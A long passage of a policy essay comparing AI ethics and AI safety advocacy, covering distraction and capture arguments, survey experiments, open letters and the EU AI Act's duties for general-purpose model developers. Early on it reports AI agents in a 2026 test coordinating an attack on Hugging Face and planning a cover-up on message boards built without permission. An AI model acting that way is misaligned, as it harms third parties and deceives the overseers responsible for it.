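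Sceptics can point to a survey, cited by Brennan and colleagues, in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. But a system well short of AGI could still help someone attack a power grid.

The events of 2026 are harder to dismiss. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* recounts how some 1,200 OpenAI agents, during a test that summer, coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face and planned a cover-up on message boards they had built without permission. The article calls for aggressive regulation, and its appearance in a left-wing magazine shows that the left is no longer uniformly sceptical of AI risk. The agents did not display superhuman intelligence, and the attack is weak evidence that AI could cause human extinction, but it is strong evidence that developers can lose control of their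 systems in ways that harm other people.

Doubting that AI could cause extinction is different from doubting that it could cause lesser catastrophes. In November 2026, the AI Now Institute reported that its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, had distinguished real concerns about AI safety from unsubstantiated claims of extinction and had recommended established risk assessment methods. Someone with this view could support much of SB 1047, which also dealt with cyberattacks on infrastructure. Someone who thinks the whole subject is company marketing could support such a bill only for its other provisions, such as whistleblower protection, and might still refuse for fear of making the marketing more credible.

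*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, comes close to arguing that long-term AI risk is real but less urgent than present harms. It treats both short-term and long-term risks as serious, but calls for policy to centre on accountability instead of speculation about AGI. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) describes the people he meets in the AI risk community as well-meaning. He argues, however, that policymakers should first work out which harms are most likely, and that there is already ample evidence of harm from systems that misclassify people.

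Likelihood alone is a poor guide to priorities. House fires are rare, but most people buy insurance before they repair a dripping tap. Salvaggio's test also favours harms that have already happened, and safety advocates fear that waiting for evidence has the same effect. But a wrongly denied benefit or a false arrest harms a known person today, and a legislature can act on it with tools it already has.

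In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell also objected that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Her objection was about who is harmed in the meantime, so a better forecast of future risks would not resolve it.

Advocates who disagree only about urgency can work together fairly easily. They can address both sets of harms in one bill, or support each other's bills in turn. Cooperation becomes difficult when legislators have time for only one bill, or when they can use a weak law on catastrophic risk as an excuse to do nothing else.

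The claim that the risk is best reduced by curbing corporate power leaves the most room for an alliance, because advocates who accept it would want many of the same measures whichever harm worried them more. Safety advocates themselves say that companies decide how quickly to train a model, how much to test it and whether to release it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI was running. A law that lets outsiders inspect such tests, or makes the company pay for the damage, would address both abuse of corporate power and loss of control.

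The Future of Life Institute now uses language similar to AI Now's. Its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 warns against "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions".

Catastrophic risk can also come from sources other than corporate power. A government could misuse a model it built itself, and a small group could adapt one that a university published. Curbing the largest companies would do little to prevent either. Safety advocates may also support measures that entrench those companies, such as licences that smaller rivals cannot afford. An ethics advocate who joined a campaign in order to limit corporate power would then have good reason to leave.

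## Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms or help companies?

Ethics advocates make two accusations against people who warn that AI could cause human extinction. The first, the distraction argument, is that these warnings draw attention and regulation away from the harm AI already does. The second is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to serve their own interests. Critics often combine the two. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that AI insiders who talk about extinction are advertising the importance of their own work and distracting from real damage. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Timnit Gebru says that claims of an existential threat are overblown and that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture."

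Warnings of extinction might make ordinary people less worried about discrimination or job loss, take up newspaper space and legislative time that would otherwise go to those subjects, or lead to rules that favour large companies. Any of these accusations could be true without the others, and the best evidence so far is about public opinion.

### Public concern about present harms

If warnings of extinction distract the public from present harms, people who have just read about extinction should rate those harms as less serious than people who have not. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments that tested this with 10,800 participants. The first (3,000 people) and third (4,800) took place in the United States, and the second (3,000) was split evenly between the United States and the United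 Kingdom.

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about present harms and a third about benefits, while the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

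The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows their effect on ratings of present harms. The P-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating of present harms | First or second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
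| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (first study, P < 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Their impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 (second study, P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (second study, P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |

Five of the six changes are increases, contrary to the distraction argument, but only one is statistically significant. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, narrowly missed significance at the 0.05 level, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the third study, so a fall as large as 0.42 points is unlikely. The claim in the paper's title is a little too confident, but the evidence favours it.

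The experiments have other limits. Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid surveys, and Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples only for ideology and gender. Each person saw five headlines in one sitting in 2024, which is very different from weeks of alarming news. Participants could also rate two risks as equally serious, but distraction matters more when people have to choose, for example between two campaigns seeking donations. Hoes and Gilardi had some participants rank the risks, which is closer to such a choice, but they based their conclusion on the ratings.

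Extinction warnings may also move the public less than either side assumes. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have not produced sustained mobilization. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when messages focus on nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. The researchers work for campaigning and policy organizations that want the public to act, so they had an interest in finding a message that works. If they are right, safety advocates have a practical reason to campaign on present harms too.

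### Newspapers and legislatures

A finding about public opinion doesn't settle what legislators do. A legislature has time for only a few AI bills a year, and its members decide which witnesses to hear. Voters who worry about biased hiring software will rarely choose a candidate because of it, while a company that would have to comply with a bill can send lobbyists to every meeting. Even if Hoes and Gilardi are right about the public, a committee could still spend its year on extinction because the most famous witnesses wanted to discuss it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, also concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

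A better test would be to count news articles, hearings, grants and bills on each subject over several years. If the distraction argument is right, present harms should receive less attention after a burst of extinction warnings than they otherwise would have. If attention to both rises together, the argument looks doubtful. But it is hard to know what would have happened without the warnings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises this problem with the related claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. ChatGPT may have caused the investment, and the investment may then have led to more concern about extinction. Even if the warnings did attract money to AI, that would not show that present harms received less attention.

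News coverage gives the critics some support. Prospect observes that Jacob Coxon's warning in the autumn of 2026 contained nothing new, since Nick Bostrom had published a book on the danger in 2014, yet it set off a political scramble. A dramatic warning can dominate the news for a while, but without it editors might have covered something unrelated to AI rather than wage theft or surveillance.

Warnings can also prompt critics to publicize present harms. Gebru and her co-authors, for example, made their 2023 demands in reply to the pause letter. *Nature* responded to the same wave of concern with an editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and treats it as an attempt to push the subject aside, but the editorial also drew readers' attention to present risks.

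Legislatures have not consistently dropped present harms to focus on extinction, or the reverse. A committee of the British House of Lords concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee gave priority to nearer risks, such as cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material and disinformation, without ruling out catastrophe. In December 2023, after both of that year's open letters, EU negotiators agreed on rules for the most capable models and kept the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses. Colorado passed its law against algorithmic discrimination the following year. These cases show that extinction warnings don't always displace other AI legislation, though the warnings may still have delayed or weakened it.

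The US Senate is a better example for the critics. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who lead the AI Now Institute, called the Senate's nine "insight forums" on AI a "stalling tactic" that diverted momentum from legislation. But they blamed a closed process dominated by industry, not talk of extinction, and companies could have delayed a law just as well by discussing jobs or competition with China.

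Gebru has since extended the distraction argument to national security. In a CNN interview summarised in Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she objected that talk of geopolitical rivalry and future autonomous machines draws attention away from discrimination, opaque decisions and corporate power. This may be the more serious worry for a legislature, because governments can decide national security matters in secret, while the public can still debate an unlikely prediction of extinction.

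### How warnings could lead to rules that favour large companies

The capture argument can hold even if the company heads who signed the extinction statement were sincere, because the licences that Sam Altman supported could still have favoured OpenAI. If a licence required $5 million of safety testing, that would be 0.5% of the budget for a company that spends $1 billion on a model, but half the budget of a start-up with $10 million. A government without its own experts would probably also ask the leading companies which tests to require. They could sincerely recommend the tests they already use, and their rivals would then have to catch up.

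In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes this argument about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called in September 2026 for slower AI development. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he says that Amodei wants the government to mandate the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, while Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. He also says that Anthropic is ahead of its rivals, and a slowdown can help a leading company stay ahead.

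The timing is weak evidence, however, because Amodei's own explanation fits it too. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models could not yet act coherently on their own or carry out significant cyberattacks, as they could by 2026. A company might have called for a slowdown at that point either because it had taken the lead or because it had become frightened.

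Gebru's version of the capture argument is about liability. In the Democracy Now! interview, she says that AI companies lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* similarly suggests that Amodei's proposals could pre-empt government regulation. A company with this aim would need legislators to believe that the industry had the problem under control, but it would not need a licensing system.

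Amodei's plan for "embedded evaluators" shows how this might happen. Each leading company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power only because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. He argues that evaluators paid well by an AI company's funders would not be independent, and that if evaluators earned a fifth of what the employees beside them earned, many would eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

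This is a good objection to voluntary evaluators, but also an argument for giving evaluators legal powers. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Amodei has gone beyond voluntary schemes and floated a federal agency, modelled on the aviation regulator, that could test leading models and stop a dangerous release. Such an agency might burden smaller rivals, as Karpf fears, but the companies would not be policing themselves.

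### What the companies' lobbying shows

The two versions of the capture argument imply different lobbying. A company trying to exclude rivals would campaign for expensive, binding rules, while one trying to avoid liability would oppose such rules and offer voluntary commitments instead. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 even though Altman had called for licences, and large technology companies also lobbied against parts of the AI Act. This fits Gebru's version much better than the claim that companies wanted regulation to protect them from competition.

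It doesn't refute that claim, though. SB 1047 applied only to very expensive models, so it would have put few direct burdens on small developers. A company that wanted to keep start-ups out of the market had little reason to support it. A bill that burdened a company's rivals more than the company itself would be a better test. If large companies supported such bills and opposed those that fell mainly on them, that would be strong evidence of capture.

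The laws give limited support to the idea that warnings create barriers for small companies. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 created a licence that only the largest companies could afford. A future licensing law could, and companies could also capture the regulator when it decides which tests are good enough.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejects the accusations of hype, distraction and capture altogether. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power at 10% or more. He also notes that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Both points are strong evidence that the industry didn't invent the danger to sell its products. But they don't refute Karpf's argument, because an executive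 who sincerely believes the warnings can still propose a self-serving rule.

The warnings may also be bad for business. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that the warnings have encouraged politicians to call for pauses in data-centre construction just as AI companies need rapid growth to justify their valuations. Companies could accept some of that risk if they expected to shape the resulting law, but it would be reckless to take it just for marketing.

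People well outside the ethics camp also suspect the companies' motives. In TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, the US vice president says that their requests for regulation look like "a bit of a Trojan horse." Opponents of AI regulation can therefore use the capture argument as easily as people who want more regulation. Ethics advocates who rely on this argument may help to defeat all rules unless they say which ones they would accept.

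Legislators can also design rules that are harder for companies to capture. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues reject any new regulatory apparatus likely to concentrate power in a few companies. They recommend more transparency about automated AI research and more expertise inside government. A regulator that can run its own tests has less need to rely on a company's judgement.

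### The Superintelligence Statement

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on the technology. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* quotes the statement's two conditions for lifting the ban: "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". The institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Wozniak. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) also names Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump, as signatories.

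The capture argument fits this statement poorly. A prohibition would stop the largest companies from building the systems they are racing towards, rather than license them to continue. The demand for public support also responds to the ethics camp's complaint that technology leaders and academics make decisions for everyone else. But the statement doesn't explain how to measure that support, and it includes no demands on discrimination or labour, so an ethics advocate could still call it a distraction.

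Some people who work on present harms may well be among the statement's 65,000 signatories, but that would not mean DAIR or AI Now had endorsed it. Several leading ethics advocates, including Bender and Gebru, reject its premise.

The left is divided on this question. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI research until the United States had a strict safety regime. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Phillips (2026) defends Sanders against writers on the left who see such warnings as hype that benefits technology companies. Sanders and Casar are politicians rather than representatives of the ethics camp, but their plan shows that fear of catastrophe can lead to proposals that the companies would have strong reason to oppose.

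### "Pacing the Frontier"

The next major letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from inside the companies. Published on 28 July, it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories say that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the systems. They also say that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone.

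The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, and a later version listed 1,386. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Anthropic said it was "glad to see broad agreement" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Unlike the 2023 pause letter, it did not call for an immediate slowdown. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a sympathetic post on the blog thezvi, explains that this allowed people to sign even if they thought it was too early for a slowdown or saw the risks differently.

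The signatories disagreed with one another in comments quoted by The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach over panic in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved, which is close to what Gebru fears.

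Only employees could sign the letter, so the absence of well-known ethics advocates from the list isn't evidence of their views. All the original signatories worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). One of them, Laura Weidinger of Google, has published research on the ethical and social harms of language models. In her comment on the letter, she objected to a "mindless race" without assurances on governance, safety or the public interest.

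Some critics saw the letter as an attempt by large companies to keep out competitors, though it proposes no licence, threshold or test that could do so. The companies also disagree about what would benefit them. On the day that Meta's chief scientist signed, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival companies for spreading "doom" and argued against tight control of AI. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made the simpler objection that the companies could just stop. The signatories answer that a company that stops alone will be overtaken, but this doesn't excuse it from precautions it can take without being overtaken. Anthropic, for example, later paused some of its riskier training for several weeks without waiting for its competitors.

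Whether the tools would serve the public depends on who controls them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body that would test leading models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown. The Tribune objects that AI companies would have too much influence over the body's operation and funding. An ethics advocate could support the power to slow AI development and still oppose giving it to such a body. A public agency with its own budget, seats for workers and civil rights groups, and the legal power to block a release would address much of that objection.

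## How both camps demanded duties for model developers in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated uses of AI. Software for hiring or credit scoring counted as high-risk, and its supplier had to manage the risks, document the system and test it. A general-purpose model did not count as high-risk, even if other companies built hiring tools on it. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, pointed out that this effectively exempted the developers of such models from several of the law's requirements.

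Between October 2022 and December 2023, organisations and researchers from both camps asked the EU to close this gap. They mostly wrote separate documents with different partners, but their demands were very similar.

### What a developer and a deploying firm can each fix

Suppose a retailer builds a tool for screening job applications on another company's language model that has picked up a bias against Muslims from its training text. The retailer can detect the bias by running the same 1,000 CVs through the tool twice, changing only the names. If the tool recommends 300 applicants in the first run and only 240 when they have Muslim names, the test has revealed a problem. The retailer can then hide the names, ask a recruiter to read the rejected applications, or stop using the tool.

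Hiding the names may not be enough, because the model can also infer religion from a language or from voluntary work at a mosque. The retailer can't trace the bias to its source either, since it has no access to the training data.

The developer can examine and change that data, then retrain the model, and the correction will reach every product built on the new version. But the developer doesn't know which jobs the retailer is filling, what score an applicant needs, or whether anyone reads the rejected applications. A model that passes all the developer's tests could still discriminate in this tool.

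Each company can therefore fix only part of the problem. The Commission's draft put nearly all the legal responsibility on the retailer, including for the quality of data it had never seen.

### The joint letter of October 2022

On 25 October 2022, about five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, ten organisations sent members of the European Parliament a letter, *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022). The Future of Life Institute published it, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022). The institute signed the letter with The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, and eight digital-rights and civil-liberties groups: Access Now, Bits of Freedom, Electronic Frontier Norway, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, European Digital Rights (EDRi), Homo Digitalis, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties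 and Panoptykon.

All the specific harms the letter lists had already happened. General-purpose systems had spread extremist content, encouraged self-harm, shown anti-Muslim bias and revealed personal data. The letter doesn't mention extinction, weapons or loss of control, although the Future of Life Institute worries about all three.

The signatories aimed their demands at "only a handful of providers", which had huge computing resources and employed the best researchers. They argued that one system could support several hundred products, and that any failure in it would appear in all of them. They wanted developers to meet every requirement the draft set for high-risk systems, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation, and tests of accuracy and robustness. The companies that used the models would still have to provide human oversight and do extra testing for their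 own high-risk uses.

A careful retailer can catch some failures before they carry over, but it will only test for faults it has thought of, and hundreds of other companies would have to find the same faults independently.

This was an alliance between safety organisations and digital-rights groups, and neither DAIR nor the AI Now Institute signed. It still shows that safety advocates could campaign entirely on present harms when the remedy suited them. A developer that has to document its data and test for bias needs staff, records and procedures that it could also use to test for dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute therefore had good reason to support these duties, whichever harms its partners chose as examples.

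### The AI Now and DAIR brief of April 2023

The ethics camp's main document on general-purpose AI was *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI” in the EU’s AI Act* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023). Its eight authors came mainly from DAIR, AI Now and Mozilla. It was published on 13 April 2023, less than two weeks after DAIR's reply to the pause letter, but it was not a response to that letter. Sarah Myers West of AI Now says in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* (Hendrix, 2023) that discussion of the brief began before ChatGPT came out.

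The Mozilla Foundation counted 57 people and institutions that joined the authors, and some of them worked on catastrophic risk. Dan Hendrycks signed less than seven weeks before his Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement. Six people from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies the risks of advanced AI, also signed, as did four from The Future Society. All of them signed as individuals. None of the nine institutional signatories was a safety organisation, and nobody signed for the Future of Life Institute.

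The quarrel over the pause letter therefore didn't stop individual safety researchers from supporting a brief that Timnit Gebru had co-written. Supporting it was easy because it took no position on extinction. Mozilla's announcement was less neutral. In it, Mozilla Foundation president Mark Surman cited Gebru and said that people should focus on regulation "rather than being distracted by hype".

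The two documents overlap on most points:

| Question | Joint letter, October 2022 | Brief, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems? | Any that can perform, or adapt to, a range of distinct tasks | The same broad category, including face recognition and models that allocate welfare |
| Which harms? | Extremist content, self-harm, bias, leaks of personal data | Hate speech, bias, leaks of personal data, surveillance behind training data |
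| What must developers do? | Meet all the requirements for high-risk systems | Answer for data and design choices from data collection onwards |
| What must deployers do? | Oversee and test their specific high-risk uses | Answer for the context in which they use the model |
| Can developers disclaim responsibility? | Duties apply however the model reaches customers | A standard legal disclaimer must not remove their duties |
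| How should developers evaluate models? | Test accuracy and robustness | Avoid narrow benchmarks and consult civil society and outside researchers |

The point about disclaimers was a response to the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments. The Council's text put some duties on developers but exempted those who excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. A developer could have written "not for use in hiring" in its documentation and left the retailer responsible for a bias it couldn't trace. Gebru and colleagues compared such disclaimers to privacy notices, which people rarely read or understand.

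They also raised a more radical objection to testing, warning that evaluation could become a "superficial checkbox exercise" because researchers had not agreed on how to measure the harms of general-purpose models. An average can hide a serious failure. If a face recognition system is 99% accurate for the group that makes up 95% of the test images and only 80% accurate for everyone else, its overall accuracy is still about 98%.

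This is a problem for the joint letter's demand, because "accuracy" has no clear meaning for a model without a defined task. A regulator could have satisfied the letter with the kind of benchmark that the brief criticized. The brief's wide consultation would help a regulator choose better tests, but an official would still have to decide what counts as a pass. Safety advocates also concede that current tests can't rule out dangerous capabilities, so the two camps agreed that the tests were weak before they agreed on what to do about it.

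### Outside assessors and control over customers

After the Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, the AI Act entered the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle a law's final text. The Parliament had proposed duties for developers of "foundation models", its term for models that are trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. Article 28b would have required these developers to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law.

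The Future of Life Institute wanted these duties to apply to all general-purpose systems. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, cited both discrimination against disadvantaged communities and cheap chemical, biological and cyber weapons. They asked for assessment by an accredited outside body, arguing that trusting companies "to self-police" would not protect people's health, safety or rights. They also wanted the disclaimer removed.

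Organisations that study AI's effects on society made similar demands. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) recommends outside assessment before a foundation model reaches the market. The institute's reason was that companies' self-assessments, and audits by contractors they choose, had consistently proved worse than accredited or government audits. The paper also recommends that developers notify regulators when they begin large training runs, and it combines these measures with rights for affected people and a possible citizens' assembly.

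The demands differed more on the relationship between developers and their customers. Brakel and Uuk wanted "know-your-customer" checks, in which a developer would ask each business customer how it planned to use the model, monitor whether it kept to that use, and restrict access if it did not. These checks make sense if the main fear is that a customer will build a weapon. But AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Act and General Purpose AI* (2023) describes developers as already powerful enough to impose their contract terms on customers. AlgorithmWatch wanted regulators to check that these terms were fair.

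Badly designed customer checks could harm a small firm. A developer might use them to learn the firm's business plans, or cut off its access and claim safety as the reason. Brakel and Uuk addressed the first risk by proposing that developers should not gain access to commercially sensitive information. The safety proposal is compatible with ethics advocates' demand to limit corporate power if a regulator also supervises the checks. Without that supervision, the checks would add to that power.

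AlgorithmWatch also made demands that the safety organisations did not. It wanted both developers and deployers to assess their effects on fundamental rights, with attention to the workers who help train models. It also wanted individuals to be able to object to a system or demand an explanation. These proposals came from a workshop of academics and civil society representatives.

### What the companies asked for

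Companies had far more contact with the negotiators than either camp did. In *Byte by byte* (2023), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, counted 277 meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament had registered by 12 October 2023. Of these, 185 were with companies and trade associations, and about one in ten were with civil society. Senior Commission officials met industry 84 times, civil society 12 times and academics once.

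Meeting counts only measure access, but documents that the group obtained from the Swedish government show what the companies wanted. Microsoft asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed a duty to disclose copyrighted training material. Meta sent governments a 134-page table that set out the three institutions' positions beside its own suggested wording.

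In October, negotiators considered a separate tier for very capable models, with regular checks by independent auditors. The industry was divided, with Microsoft wanting the law to cover only the most capable models and Google asking negotiators to reject the tier.

Microsoft's position could also have divided the two camps. People concerned only with catastrophe might have accepted it, because developers of the most capable models would still have had duties. Ethics advocates would have lost the rules for every smaller model, including one that rejects job applicants because of their religion. The Future of Life Institute had asked for the broader scope in July, so it agreed with the ethics advocates on this point.

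### The proposal for self-regulation

The negotiations nearly collapsed in November. At a meeting of a Council technical committee on the 9th, governments opposed any regulation of foundation models. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. France, Germany and Italy led the opposition, under pressure from their own AI companies.

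Germany, France and Italy then circulated a paper supporting "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) quotes their argument that the risks lie in the application of AI "rather than in the technology itself". Under their proposal, developers would have published model cards, which describe a model's capabilities and limits. According to the news service Agence Europe, developers would also have published the results of bias studies.

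The plan was weak on enforcement. The governments wanted no sanctions at first, and Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reports that penalties would have followed only after systematic breaches and an analysis of what had gone wrong. A developer could have skipped its study of bias for years without paying a fine. One parliamentary official called the proposal "a declaration of war".

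The governments had a reasonable concern about cost. France hoped that Mistral, a start-up with eighteen employees, would produce a European rival to ChatGPT, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. A duty that OpenAI could easily afford might have seriously burdened either company. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and by then an adviser to Mistral, argued that the Parliament's rules would effectively ban European language models. But lighter duties for small developers would have answered the concern about cost without exempting Google and OpenAI.

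Self-regulation didn't benefit all small businesses. AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023) reports that the European Digital SME Alliance, which represented 45,000 businesses, wanted the EU to regulate foundation models. Most small firms buy access to models rather than build them. If the law placed no duties on developers, these firms would have to handle the consequences of design choices they couldn't inspect.

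Both sides lobbied hard in the last weeks. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 17 November that the German and French industry associations BDI and MEDEF had written to the negotiators to oppose a two-tier system. On 27 November, technology associations complained in DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023) that the proposals' definitions were unclear. The same day, Amnesty International's secretary general told the three governments to stop delaying the law, according to Agence Europe.

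Control AI, a safety campaign group, published a YouGov poll two days later. In *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, Davies (2023) reports that more than 80% of the 1,000 respondents in France, Germany, Italy and Spain wanted developers to be liable for damage, instead of the smaller businesses that distribute or use their models. The poll is weak evidence of how people would weigh liability against other goals, because few respondents would choose to blame a small business for a large company's mistake. But it shows that a safety group was campaigning for the same division of responsibility as the ethics camp.

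### The Avaaz letter

The clearest joint campaign of these weeks came from Avaaz, an online campaign organisation. Its open letter, on the page *Big Tech companies are threatening the AI Act*, is undated but says EU leaders would decide "in two weeks". The final round of talks began on 6 December, so the letter is probably from late November 2023.

The twelve signatories were Avaaz, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, Defend Democracy, digiQ, Ekō, the European Public Service Union, Fair Vote UK, the Future of Life Institute, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, #jesuislà, Corporate Europe Observatory and AI Forensics. They demanded that negotiators keep compulsory fundamental-rights impact assessments for all high-risk uses, public and private, and reject the idea that voluntary codes are enough to regulate general-purpose models.

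The demands support each other in practice. Before using a hiring tool, the retailer would have had to consider how it might harm applicants, consult the people affected, and ask the tool's developers or suppliers whether anyone had tested it for those harms. The retailer could do this properly only if the underlying model's developer had run tests and had to share the results. That developer, in turn, would learn more about how its model affected people.

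The letter's evidence is also about present harm. The letter mentions the rights to employment and privacy, and its campaign page describes an AI system in Croatia that ranked women with young children lower for employability. The Future of Life Institute again endorsed a campaign that did not mention extinction.

Corporate Europe Observatory's signature is more surprising. That same month, the group wrote in *Byte by byte* that talk of existential risk had helped large companies gain access to politicians and distract from current harms. Yet it signed a letter with one of the best-known organisations that warn of existential risk. Apparently it objected to how companies used those warnings but was willing to work with people who gave them sincerely.

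Digital-rights groups, a union federation and opponents of corporate lobbying made up most of the coalition. The two camps' leading organisations did not ally with each other. DAIR and AI Now did not sign the Avaaz letter, and the Future of Life Institute had not signed their brief.

Many rights groups also worked on other parts of the law. In September, more than sixty organisations called for impact assessments and more accountability for public authorities (Agence Europe, *‘AI Act’, some sixty organisations call for mandatory impact assessments*). An October letter published by Amnesty International (2023) objected to exemptions for police, migration authorities and national security. Amnesty International's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023), from 70 groups and 34 experts, focused on police AI. It appeared on 8 December, after negotiators had settled the rules for general-purpose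 models.

### What each camp won and lost

The negotiators dealt with these models during the first 22 hours of the talks, according to Agence Europe. They agreed on the whole law on the night of 8 to 9 December. The final text imposes binding duties on developers instead of relying on self-regulation alone. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

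Safety advocates got the upper tier, including its duty to evaluate models with systemic risk, but developers can do the evaluations themselves. The Act doesn't require the outside assessment before release that the Future of Life Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute had asked for, or the regular independent audits that negotiators had considered in October. It doesn't require know-your-customer checks either.

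Ethics advocates got the lower tier of duties, which covers ordinary general-purpose models. Developers must publish a summary of training content, despite the companies' objections to copyright disclosure, and record known or estimated energy use. These duties resemble the documentation demands in DAIR's reply to the pause letter, but the Act has no corresponding rule on the working conditions of people who label data or review harmful content. It also doesn't meet the 2022 letter's demand to apply all the requirements for high-risk systems to every general-purpose model.

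*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes the result as a move from "high" to "systemic" risk. This compromise gave both camps something, because systemic risk includes threats to fundamental rights as well as catastrophes. It also left developers of smaller models with few duties beyond paperwork, even if their models were biased.

The retailer's position improved less than the campaigners had hoped. The model's developer must now give the retailer information about what the model can and can't do, but the retailer must still make sure that its hiring tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems. A weaker form of the disclaimer also survived in Article 25. If the retailer adapts a finished chatbot instead of building on a model, and the chatbot's maker has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, the maker doesn't have to hand over the documentation the retailer needs.

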